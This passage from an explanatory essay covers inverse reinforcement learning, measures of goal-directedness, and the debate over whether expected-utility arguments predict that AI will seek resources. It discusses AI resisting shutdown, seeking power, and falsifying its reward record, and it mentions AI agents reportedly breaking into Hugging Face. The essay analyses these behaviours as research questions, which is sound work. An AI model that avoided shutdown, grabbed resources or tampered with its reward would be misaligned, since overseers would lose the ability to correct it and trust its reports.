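The engineer could also have the program work out the judge's reward function from her past sentences. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. The program starts with somebody's behaviour and searches for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise, which is the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gives methods for an observer who knows the agent's whole policy and for one who has only watched it act a limited number of times.

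A reward function would be more useful than a record of behaviour because it also applies to cases that the record doesn't cover. For example, the program can't sentence an arsonist using only a record of how the judge sentenced burglars, but it could do so using a reward function that correctly describes how she weighs the harm done against the chance of reform.

### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

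A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, and so does the utility function that gives every history the same number. Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, which Ng and Russell call degeneracy. They suggest choosing one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule of thumb excludes the zero reward, but it favours explanations in which the agent cares a great deal about its choice, and an investor who sold in a crash may have been almost indifferent.

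Many later methods assume instead that the agent makes mistakes, but fewer when more is at stake. In the usual version, the odds of choosing one action over another are e^(βd), where d is the difference in their value to the agent and β measures how reliably it picks the better one. With β = 1, an investor who sells in 80 per cent of similar crashes must value selling above holding by ln 4, or about 1.4. If every outcome were worth the same to him, he would sell in only half of them. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* argues on these grounds that the example of a constant reward wrongly suggests that reward functions can never be identified.

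Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly what stays ambiguous even with unlimited data. They found that we learn less from a perfect agent than from a noisy one of this kind, because perfect behaviour shows only which action is best and not by how much. But many rewards fit the noisy agent too. We can attach any number Φ to each state and change the reward for going from state s to state s′ by action a to

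R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount. Over a whole history the added terms cancel, except for the number attached to the starting state, which the agent can't change. For example, suppose one investor cares only about his final wealth, while another enjoys each day's gains exactly as much as he dislikes equal losses. If neither discounts the future, they will always make the same choices.

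That difference matters to someone who wants to know what goes on in the investor's mind, but not to someone who only wants to trade on his behalf in the same market, because both rewards lead to the same policy.

### When the odds change

Other rewards fit the same behaviour in one market but would lead to different behaviour in the next. The investor from the first section gains 30,000 dollars by holding rather than selling if the market recovers, and loses 20,000 if it falls further. If the two are equally likely and he cares only about money, holding is worth 5 to him on average, in thousands of dollars. A second man might secretly hope for a crash while he holds, so that a recovery is worth −20 to him and a further fall is worth 30. Holding is also worth 5 to him on average, so he behaves in the same way, including making the same mistakes.

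If the chance of a further fall rises to 80 per cent, holding is worth 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = −10 to the ordinary investor, who now tends to sell. It is worth 0.2 × (−20) + 0.8 × 30 = 20 to the other man, who tends to hold. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if an action's possible results have different probabilities in a new environment, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly could give that action any average reward.

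Watching the agent in both markets solves the problem here. If a is the worth of a recovery and b the worth of a further fall, the ordinary investor's behaviour gives two equations, 0.5a + 0.5b = 5 and 0.2a + 0.8b = −10, whose only solution is a = 30 and b = −20. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing a noisy agent in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount rates, determines its whole reward function up to a constant.

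Such observations aren't always available. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*, accept that many rewards will fit and propose choosing what to do in the new setting by averaging the policies that follow from those rewards. That may be a sensible hedge, but the average policy needn't be the best one under any of the rewards.

### Beliefs and desires

So far the observer has known what the agent expects. If we have to infer that too, no choice between bets can separate what the agent expects from what it values. Suppose Nora and Tom both face the investor's decision. Nora thinks a recovery and a further fall are equally likely, but a dollar is worth twice as much to her in a fall because she would probably lose her job. Tom values a dollar equally in both cases but thinks a further fall is twice as likely as a recovery.

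| | Nora | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of recovery | ½ | ⅓ |
| Chance of a further fall | ½ | ⅔ |
| Worth of a dollar after a recovery | 1 | 1 |
| Worth of a dollar after a further fall | 2 | 1 |
| Holding compared with selling | ½ × 30 − ½ × 2 × 20 = −5 | ⅓ × 30 − ⅔ × 20 = −3.3 |

Nora and Tom both sell, whereas someone with Nora's beliefs and Tom's values would hold, because their expected utility from holding would be ½ × 30 − ½ × 20 = 5. For any bet that gains x dollars after a recovery and loses y after a fall, Nora's expected utility is ½x − y and Tom's is ⅓x − ⅔y, which is two thirds of hers, so they accept and refuse exactly the same bets. In general, doubling the weight on what happens in a crash has the same effect on choices as doubling the odds of a crash relative to everything else.

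Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but it doesn't rule this out, because the probabilities are unique only if we describe the agent with a utility function that doesn't depend on the state. That convention gives Nora the same description as Tom, which gets her beliefs wrong.

An observer can't tell them apart by how they respond to news either. Suppose both read a report of a kind that appears three times as often before a fall as before a recovery. Nora's odds of a fall go from 1:1 to 3:1 and Tom's from 2:1 to 6:1. Because Nora gives money double weight in a fall, they still agree on every bet. Paying them for accurate forecasts wouldn't help, even under a scheme where anyone who values money equally in all states does best by reporting honestly. Nora values it more in a fall, so before reading the report she would do best by giving the chance of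 a fall as two thirds, as Tom does.

We could ask her, without payment, what she expects, or we could wait. If the market recovers after half of the next hundred such falls, Tom has reason to change his forecast and start holding, while Nora has no reason to change anything. Even this assumes that what she wants stays the same while she learns, which we have not observed.

### Planners and rewards

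An observer who doesn't know how well the agent reasons can infer even less about its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into a policy, including all her skill and biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, and many other pairs of planner and reward function would have produced the same one.

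Consider a man who holds his shares in calm markets and sells in every crash. At least four pairs fit everything he would ever do, and an automated adviser that wanted to serve him would have to treat each of them differently:

| What he wants | How he plans | What the adviser should do in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | Well in calm markets, badly in a crash | Delay his order to sell |
| Wealth, and relief from fear | Well | Sell at once |
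| Losses and dread | Always picks the worst option by his own standard | Keep him in the market |
| Nothing | Follows a habit whatever his reward | It makes no difference |

The third row is the second with both parts reversed. A perfect minimiser of −R does exactly what a perfect maximiser of R does, because making −R as small as possible makes R as large as possible. The last row works because a planner that ignores its reward fits any reward, including zero. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same reasoning to show that, for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward. So we can't learn anything about the reward from behaviour unless we assume something about the planner. Without such an assumption, the adviser has no safe policy either. Whichever policy it adopts, under some reward function that fits the man's behaviour, that policy falls short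 of the best possible result by at least half the largest shortfall that any policy could have.

Watching the man in more markets doesn't remove this ambiguity, because his policy already specifies what he would do in all of them. In the panic-selling section, we considered offering him a locked account he couldn't check for a year. Accepting it would suggest that he wanted relief. But a planner that goes wrong in a crash could also go wrong when offered a locked account during one. The test works only if we assume his errors have a limited and recognisable form.

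### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When there are too many hypotheses, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, "he wants wealth but panics" is no simpler than "he wants losses and always fails to get them", although it sounds simpler.

Any such program contains the policy in a compressed form, since we can recover the policy by running the planner on the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But we can build at least three absurd pairs from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so their programs are close to the shortest possible. The first uses Shah's scoring from the second section, which gives a point for each step that follows the policy, and a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward.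 The second reverses both signs, so that each such step loses a point and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. The third has a reward of zero and a planner that always outputs the policy.

A sensible pair is probably longer, because it has to specify which of the man's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. People will pay more for goods after thinking of a high number, even an irrelevant one like the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what they want would have to include how much of each price is due to the bias. The policy doesn't contain this information, and people from different cultures, or the same person on different days, would fill it in differently. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of the argument only as a conjecture. They also admit that program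 length depends on the programming language, and that someone could invent a language in which the right answer is the shortest.

The argument about reversed signs depends on much weaker assumptions, because putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward barely lengthens a program in any ordinary programming language. So even if the conjecture is false and the sensible pairs are as short as the absurd ones, we still can't use simplicity to tell whether the man wants wealth and relief or losses and dread.

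### Assumptions about human error

To infer what people want from their behaviour, we could assume something about how they go wrong. The noisy model from earlier in this section assumes that errors are random, but panic isn't. If our man wants only wealth and sells in 80 per cent of crashes out of fear, the model will represent his panic as a preference for selling. Collecting more data will increase the probability it assigns to this wrong answer. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit either the perfect or the noisy model, so their results about what we can recover from behaviour don't directly apply to people.

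Owain Evans and colleagues built more specific models, in which people plan only a short way ahead or discount the future in a way that makes them change their minds. They then inferred the bias and the preferences together. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends Skalse's kind of analysis to agents whose discounting makes them change their minds. These methods can work because they allow only a few kinds of planner.

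Armstrong and Mindermann argue that some such assumptions are necessary and that observation alone can't supply them, so they call them "normative assumptions". People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share assumptions of this kind. This seems right, and it makes the result less alarming. The assumption that hardly anybody wants losses for their own sake is enough to rule out the third row of the table. But it doesn't help us choose between the first two rows, where people do disagree about what counts as a mistake. As we saw, even somebody who knew the man's calm and frightened preferences would need a further principle to say which of them the adviser should serve.

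Another reply is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, and he can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice is a program, we can read its code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below one half.

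We can settle the question from the code only if we know what its parts represent. A variable named "chance of winning" might track something else, and the parts of a brain or a neural network have no names. Still, the example shows that two agents can make the same choices and have different goals, at least on the psychological reading.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a different approach, arguing that we are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. We can predict a planet's path from physical laws, which he called taking the physical stance. With a chess player or a fox, it is usually easier to assume that it has beliefs and goals and predict that it will act on them, which he called taking the intentional stance. On this view, goals are a matter of degree, and we don't have to decide whether a thermostat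 really wants the room to be warm. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) is part of a research programme on the sense in which a thermostat behaves as though it were an agent, even if it isn't one.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's distinction into a calculation. It describes a system either as a device, by stating directly which output follows each input, or as an agent, by stating what it optimises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each description from the system's behaviour. The paper illustrates this with an object moving around a small grid. Simpler goals start with a higher probability, and the calculation allows the agent to make occasional random moves.

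Suppose a mouse makes 20 left or right turns in a maze, each towards some cheese. Describing it as a device means listing the turns, which takes 20 bits. Suppose that describing it as an agent that "finds the cheese" takes only 12. If we start with no preference between agents and devices and halve a description's probability for each bit, the agent description is 2⁸ = 256 times as probable. For the twitching robot from the second section, any utility function that picks out its twitches must contain the list of twitches, so calling it an agent saves no bits, and the device description is slightly more probable.

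Simplicity helps more here than it did with the planner and the reward, because we only need to know whether any goal gives a short description of the behaviour, not which goal is the right one. It is less help in choosing between goals, since "avoids the cheese, and always fails" is almost as short as "seeks the cheese".

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a measure on the same principle that works for a particular utility function. An agent's policy is goal-directed towards a utility function U to the extent that we can predict its actions by supposing that it is optimising U. To avoid counting only perfect agents, they consider every level of expected utility that an agent could reach. For each level, they find the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. (Entropy is a measure of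 randomness, hence the name.) They then take whichever of these policies predicts the agent's actual behaviour best, and compare it with pure guessing:

MEG(π) = max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(action | what the agent observes) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the agent's policy, q ranges over the maximally random policies, n is the number of available actions, and the sum covers all the agent's decisions. The average E is over what happens when the agent follows π.

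Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and runs towards it 80 per cent of the time. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. With a single decision, the maximally random policies are the noisy choosers we met earlier, which run towards the cheese with probability

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)).

The best predictor of this mouse gives it an 80 per cent chance of getting the cheese, so β = ln 2. The predictor's average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln ½ = −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. One that always ran left would score 0, because it would get the cheese only half the time, so knowing where the cheese was wouldn't help us predict its choice.

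A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, with β = −ln 2. MacDermott and colleagues point out that a policy that minimises a utility scores as highly as one that maximises it. They defend this by arguing that the measure shows how unlikely the result is to be an accident, and that missing the cheese every time takes as much steering as finding it.

Oddly, a panic seller who always sells in a crash gets the maximum score for wealth, 0.69, although holding would make him richer on average. He gets it because he reliably does the worse thing. If selling always brings relief, he scores 0.69 for relief too. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that one could make the score negative for policies that do worse than chance, which would give him −0.69 for wealth. That fits common sense, but it assumes that people aren't perfect minimisers, which is one of the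 assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann said we have to supply ourselves.

The measure also cannot separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent's actions can affect one thing only through another, the agent is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate thing as towards the final one. If the woman's campaign could affect her peace of mind only by ruining her partner, her score for his ruin would be at least as high as her score for peace of mind, whichever was her actual goal.

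### Experiments on a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated world of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and at each step there is a 30 per cent chance that wind also pushes the agent up one square. The agent gets 10 points in the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 everywhere else. They computed goal-directedness towards this reward, and also trained a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicted the agent's behaviour.

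Both scores fell when the agent acted at random more often. When it acted at random 10 per cent of the time, it scored 2.4 for the actual reward and 26.1 for the best utility function the network found. At 90 per cent, both scores were below 0.1.

They then gave perfect agents easier tasks by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge of the corner:

| Length of goal region | Score for the actual reward | Score for the best utility function found |
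|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the actual reward mostly fell, because many policies do well at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence that an agent is aiming for the reward. The other score stayed high because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if only those counted. In the first row, the network's utility function scored lower than the actual reward. An exact search over all utility functions would have scored at least as high as the actual reward, so the scores in the last column are only lower bounds.

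### Do these measures answer the triviality objection?

Behaviour can show what an agent is maximising if somebody chooses the outcomes sensibly. MacDermott and colleagues note that any policy without randomness gets the maximum score for goals defined over its own actions. A mouse that always runs left scores 0 for the cheese but 0.69 for running left. For the same reason, they say, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would tell us little. They therefore score an agent only for things other than its actions, such as its position in a grid. Economists use the same restriction when they test choices between bundles of goods. The restriction fails if, for example, a trading program's state includes a complete log of its trades, because its actions are then part of the outcome again. Orseau and colleagues instead avoid trivial results by giving complicated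 goals a lower probability from the start.

A low score is also weak evidence that an agent has no goal, because we may have measured the wrong thing. A mouse that ignores cheese may be looking for water. The score also covers only the situations the agent encounters, so two policies that differ only in their first step can lead to different parts of the world and get completely different scores. MacDermott and colleagues compare the measure with a method by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which counts a system as an agent if it would adapt its behaviour to changes in how its actions affect the world. If we taught the mouse that running left now leads to cheese on the right, a mouse that wanted cheese would change direction. Scoring it before and after such changes would give better evidence of a goal, but nobody had extended the measure this way when MacDermott and colleagues wrote.

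### Looking inside the model

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, start from the fact that a policy may be optimal for some reward function and still not be goal-directed. They compare two ways of picking a policy at random. One is to draw it from all possible policies, and the other is to draw a reward function and then pick a policy that is nearly optimal for it. Goal-directedness is the ratio

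P(policy | drawn by way of a reward function) / P(policy | drawn from all policies).

A policy scores higher if it is best for many reward functions than if it is best only for a few peculiar ones. The score is the probability of somebody picking that policy when they use a reward function, divided by the probability of picking it when they don't. This ratio is hard to compute, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to guess which way a given policy was picked. If both ways are equally common and the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that a reward function was involved, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. In 10,000 small artificial worlds with ten states each, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed where it was. Policies that served a reward function stayed put less often and tended to move to states from which they could reach many others.

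Xu and Rivera then tried a related idea on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, by training copies of it further on mathematics problems. The training signal came from only one random word-piece in each answer for some copies, ten for others, and all of them for the rest. These stand in for reward functions that give rewards rarely or often, since an agent with rare rewards has to plan further ahead. A classifier learned to distinguish the three kinds of copy using their activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers as it runs. When they tested it on copies trained on a different set of problems, it still put the three kinds in the right order.

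One can detect some traces of a model's training in its activations, without relying on its behaviour. But this falls well short of detecting its goals. A model that learns from one word-piece per answer isn't obviously planning further ahead than one that learns from all of them, and the classifier may have picked up some other effect of sparse training. Nobody could check its results against the models' real goals, because the only labels available recorded the training method.

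MacDermott and colleagues hope to combine the two approaches by measuring how well a network's behaviour fits utility functions defined over its own internal states. We might then find that, during a market crash, the program acts on some internal quantity that rises with the size of the fall. As with the variables in Alice's code, we would still have to establish whether that quantity was a forecast of further losses or something closer to fear.

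## Does describing an AI as a utility maximiser tell us how it will behave?

Even if we can't yet read an AI system's goals from its behaviour or its activations, we might hope to predict something from its intelligence alone. Steve Omohundro proposed an argument of this kind in 2007 and 2008, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it. It runs roughly as follows:

- If an agent's choices don't fit expected utility theory, others can exploit it with trades that leave it with less of something it values.
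- Advanced AI systems will avoid this kind of exploitation.
- They will therefore behave as if they were maximising expected utility.
- A maximiser pursues goals, and for most goals it helps to have more resources and to stop people from interfering.

If the argument works, we can expect dangerous behaviour from machines that nobody has designed yet.

### A money pump and an airline passenger

Suppose a trading program has the same preferences as Herb, the investor who preferred Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. It will pay a dollar for any swap it likes. A dealer who knows this can make it three offers:

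| Offer | Share it then holds | Cash |
|---|---|---|
| (Start) | Fiat | 100 |
| Volkswagen for Fiat and a dollar | Volkswagen | 99 |
| Renault for Volkswagen and a dollar | Renault | 98 |
| Fiat for Renault and a dollar | Fiat | 97 |

The program has its old share back and is 3 dollars poorer. If its engineers made it rank Fiat first, Renault second and Volkswagen third, it would refuse the first offer and keep its money.

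But the dealer has exploited the program only if the program's preferences concern nothing except which share it holds and how much cash it has. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, mentions someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline could claim to have money-pumped her, but she wanted to see Paris and doesn't mind having paid. The program may likewise have a preference for owning each share for a while, or for trading itself.

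### Shah's objection

Shah objects to the last step. Every policy maximises some utility function over histories, even the harmless twitching robot's. So we can't infer that an AI will pursue goals in the ordinary sense, let alone seek resources, just because it is a maximiser.

He adds that the argument should also work in a world without chance, where only transitivity matters. It would be very odd if we could infer that a machine will take over the world just from the fact that it chooses A over C whenever it chooses A over B and B over C.

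People also worry that an AI with a slightly wrong utility function would be catastrophic. Shah replies that this depends on the function. If an engineer assigns a utility of 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, the worst result is a stubbed toe. The worry makes sense when the error concerns something general, such as whether people care if their experiences are real.

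Shah accepts that AI systems may have goals. He would expect a program with an explicit utility function to pursue goals, because a function that somebody can write down has to be fairly simple. He also agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent machine that only twitches. But that relies on what we know about engineers, not on a theorem about preferences.

Ronny Fernandez accepted Shah's logic but argued that a system will seem goal-directed to us if the best way to predict it is to treat it as a maximiser. Dennett's intentional stance and Orseau and colleagues' calculation rest on the same idea. Treating a chess program as a maximiser is the best way to predict it, but for a robot that repeats one twitch, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is a simpler predictor.

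Shah replied that many people without technical training find it easiest to think of their laptop as wanting things, but that they needn't fear it will take over the world. Fernandez answered that his definition is also meant to cover mice, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it becomes a more powerful optimiser. Another commenter pointed out that to find out whether an AI is best modelled as a maximiser, we have to work out what it would do in many situations, and by then we could check directly whether it would deceive us.

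### Does inconsistency create a pressure?

Grace thinks Shah has shown only that no behaviour is impossible for a maximiser, so some behaviour could still be much more likely. She also relies on the psychological reading of a utility function. On that reading, an agent may be inconsistent given what it really prefers and believes, even if some function fits what it does.

In her example, a program called Assistant-Bot agrees to buy its owner a gym membership for 5 dollars a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for 7 dollars, then accepts a one-dollar discount for using the gym only in the evening. The owner now pays 6 dollars a week for a membership with classes he can't attend. These choices might make sense if the program likes talking to gym salesmen. But if it wants its owner to have a good membership and plenty of money, and weighs these aims differently in each comparison,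 then it is giving money away by its own standard. That is a reason to change its preferences.

Grace expects such changes to make an agent less conflicted and otherwise leave it much as it was. If it has been inconsistent about whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is unlikely to start wanting to ride a dolphin, or to want exactly the sequence of balls it has been buying. It will also get more of what it wants, because it no longer undoes its own work. She concludes that pressure towards consistency makes agents more goal-directed on average.

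She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years under it. The pressure also doesn't affect an agent that consistently values red balls more on Tuesdays, or one that has nothing like preferences.

In the comments under Grace's post, she and Shah found that they mostly agreed. An AI has weak goals if it is sometimes drawn towards some outcomes, and strong goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively. The pressure Grace describes could turn weak goals into strong ones. Shah doubts whether intelligence alone would give an AI even weak goals.

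Richard Ngo objected that nobody has explained what it means for a real machine to have these preferences. Grace had suggested in a footnote that part of an agent may count as a preference if, in many circumstances, it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes. Ngo replied that this defines preferences by behaviour again, so Shah's objection still applies. He compared expected utility to the health points of a computer game character, who dies when the points reach zero. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they suffer enough damage, but it doesn't follow that people have health points.

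Daniel Kokotajlo answered that proving doctors should triage casualties as if each had a number of health points would be a great advance, even without a definition of damage. Ngo agreed that health points could help with triage, but thought they would mislead someone designing an artificial liver. That person, in his view, needs to know about cells and tissues and would learn nothing from trying to maximise the liver's health points.

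Ngo seems right that we can't say when a machine's preferences conflict until we know which of its parts are preferences. But part of Grace's argument still holds. Assistant-Bot's owner wants to save money whether or not the program has preferences, so he has a reason to have it repaired.

### Agents that can't compare their options

The argument's supporters often say that "coherence theorems" prove its first step. Elliott Thornley examined the theorems they cite and concluded in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that none of them does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, doesn't mention trades or losses. The complete class theorem does concern strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

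Thornley focuses on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its wedding album, and adding or removing a dollar doesn't change that. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and the judge who couldn't rank justice against mercy has one too.

A dealer might try to exploit this by offering the album for the egg, and then the egg minus a dollar for the album. Neither trade goes against the agent's preferences, but if it accepts both, it ends up with something worse than it started with. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Having given up the egg, it then refuses the second trade and keeps the album.

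The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can foresee its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. If it prefers A to B, the rule forbids B. This would be a problem only if it also preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would prefer A to both, and an agent that could foresee this would not have turned A down.

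One commenter said he could complete the missing theorem by swapping any two goods the agent can't compare in whichever direction helps to exploit it, since the agent would have no reason to object, but Thornley's rule gives it one. Shah replied with a small theorem about an agent that can name what it would pay to move from any possible world to any other. If the agent never pays overall for a series of moves that ends where it began, its preferences can't be circular. Thornley accepts the proof but notes that it rules out only circular preferences, and Shah himself says that an agent with a price for every move already has complete preferences. Shah thinks Thornley's point about completeness is the same as his own, that nothing proves an AI must have preferences.

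Under Thornley's rule, an agent's choices depend on which options it has already turned down. A utility function over histories can still fit those choices, but there may be no utility function over eggs, albums and dollars that does.

Gaps in an AI's preferences might even be useful. A useful AI must prefer some plan A+ to some other plan A. Thornley points out that if its preferences are complete and transitive, it must then have a preference between shutdown and at least one of the plans. If it is indifferent between shutdown and A, for example, it must prefer A+ to shutdown, and so has a reason to avoid shutdown whenever A+ is available. An agent with a preferential gap could prefer A+ to A and still have no preference between shutdown and either plan.

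### Would an advanced AI avoid exploitation?

In *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, which Harris summarises, the philosopher Adam Bales rejects the claims that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we could then predict what AI will do. Unlike Thornley, he suspects that a money pump for completeness works if we care only about modelling behaviour. But he finds no money pump for the continuity axiom. An agent that violates it, like the person with an absolute ban on lying, might pay a penny to avoid even the smallest risk. That may be unwise, but the agent avoids a risk in return, so it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss.

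Bales also doubts that competition removes every inconsistency. Suppose three company directors rank three investments:

| Director | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose a company's board has three directors. Two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If the board votes on one pair at a time, its preferences run in a circle, although each director's are consistent. Many boards decide by majority vote even though their companies face fierce competition, so the inconsistency either does them little harm or comes with some larger benefit.

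Inconsistent preferences harm an agent only if circumstances happen to trigger a loss, or if someone who knows about the inconsistency and has the right goods to trade exploits it. Even consistent preferences don't protect an agent from lies, threats or traders who know the market better. Developers might therefore protect an AI better by teaching it about finance than by removing every circular preference. Also, if an agent describes the world in much detail, no machine could do enough computation to find the option with the highest expected utility.

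An AI that designs its own successor has a further reason not to make the successor's preferences consistent. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it will spend resources to replace C with A, which the original AI considers a change for the worse.

Bales accepts the weaker claim that developers and competition will probably push AI towards approximate consistency, especially in situations it often meets or where others are likely to exploit it. This is close to Grace's conclusion. The board example supports this claim better than it supports scepticism about all consistency, because although the directors may vote in circles about investments, they would soon notice if they kept paying to switch investments and ended up back where they started.

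### Final states and whole histories

Even if we grant the argument's first three steps and the AI does maximise expected utility, how much we can predict depends on what its utility function ranks. Imagine an AI that enters either a workshop or an empty room, then presses one of three buttons. In the workshop, each button leads to a different final state of the world. In the empty room, the buttons do nothing, so the final state is the same whichever one the AI presses.

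If we know nothing about its goals, we can draw a utility at random for each of the four final states. Three of them lie through the workshop, so the workshop is the best choice with probability ¾. If we draw a utility for each whole history instead, the buttons pressed in the empty room count as well. There are now three histories through each room:

| Utilities drawn at random over | Workshop is best | Empty room is best |
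|---|---|---|
| Final states | ¾ | ¼ |
| Whole histories | ½ | ½ |

For the first case, Alex Turner proved that if we draw rewards for states at random and the agent cares enough about the distant future, the best policies tend to keep more final states within reach. Money and computing power usually keep many states within reach, while shutdown leaves few, so his result supports the prediction that an AI will seek resources and resist interference.

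Turner also pointed out that with random utilities over whole histories, every policy is equally likely to be best. Each of our six sequences of room and button has a chance of 1/6. Learning that the AI maximises such a function therefore tells us nothing about what it will do. (This holds in a world without chance where the agent has the same number of actions at every step. If shutdown ends a history early, fewer histories run through it, and random utilities favour staying on again.)

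Turner concedes that engineers don't choose reward functions at random, but thinks we can still learn a lot from his results about the pressures that optimisation creates. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares avoid the problem by starting from a given utility function. They prove that an agent will take extra resources if these let it reach a strictly higher utility and its utility doesn't depend on whatever it takes them from. A program that maximises wealth may meet these conditions. The twitching robot doesn't, because extra money would not increase its utility.

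One reader objected that the robot might gather resources so that it could keep twitching. Shah replied that the robot might be just a random number generator connected to motors. If it breaks down on Thursday, the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns 1 to histories in which it breaks down on Thursday. A machine that tried to twitch as much as possible would be different, and Shah agrees that a superintelligent one would be dangerous.

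In a review of Shah's post, Vanessa Kosoy accepted that the description is empty without further restrictions. She thought Yudkowsky had instead meant that expected utility is the right mathematics for describing an agent that pursues goals. She suggested that the description is more informative if we restrict it to instrumental reward functions. Roughly, these can distinguish two situations only if the situations differ in what could happen next. Such a function must treat the three useless buttons alike, because the same future follows from each.

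We could also consider only simple utility functions. Shah agrees the argument then works, but says we have assumed from the start that the AI cares about something. Requiring a simple program wouldn't be enough, since a random number generator connected to motors is also simple.

A utility function can depend on the past and still help us predict behaviour. A vengeful program has to record whether its partner cheated, but if he did, we can still predict that it will seek money to hire detectives, because many different actions could ruin him and money makes more of them possible. This kind of prediction fails only when the utility function assigns utility to the agent's own movements rather than to their results, because resources then don't help the agent.

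### What training on a reward shows

In reinforcement learning, engineers often reward the results of an agent's actions, so it may seem that the agent must end up with a utility function over results. Yudkowsky argued similarly in a later comment on Shah's post, writing that any training based on later outcomes will penalise strategies that run in circles, so a preference for histories full of circular trades won't survive. He thinks this is why AI agents broke into the company Hugging Face in 2026 instead of acting on arbitrary preferences about histories.

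A reply divided his argument into two claims: that the AI cares about outcomes, and that if it does, it will seek resources. Shah had denied only that the second claim is enough by itself. The facts about training are a reason to believe the first claim. The commenter, who also expects powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, thought most of the debate should be about how strong that reason is.

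Take the trading program whose engineers rewarded it for each day's gains at a time when sharp falls kept going. At least three kinds of program would have sold after every fall:

| | Fall continues (as in training) | Fall will soon reverse | It could falsify the record of its gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a habit of selling | Sells | Sells | Does nothing |
| Wants the portfolio to grow | Sells | Holds, if it foresees the reversal | Does nothing |
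| Wants a high recorded reward | Sells | Holds, if it foresees the reversal | Falsifies it |

Training covered only the first column, where all three programs behave identically and earn the same reward. Differences in reward therefore can't explain why training produced one program rather than another, and the program need not represent the reward at all.

More varied training would narrow the possibilities. If the engineers included price falls that reversed, a program with a blind habit of selling would earn less, and training would probably change it. To separate the other two possibilities, they would have to let the program falsify its record and reward it according to a second record that it couldn't alter. They can do this for each kind of cheating they think of, but a program may later encounter one they didn't anticipate.

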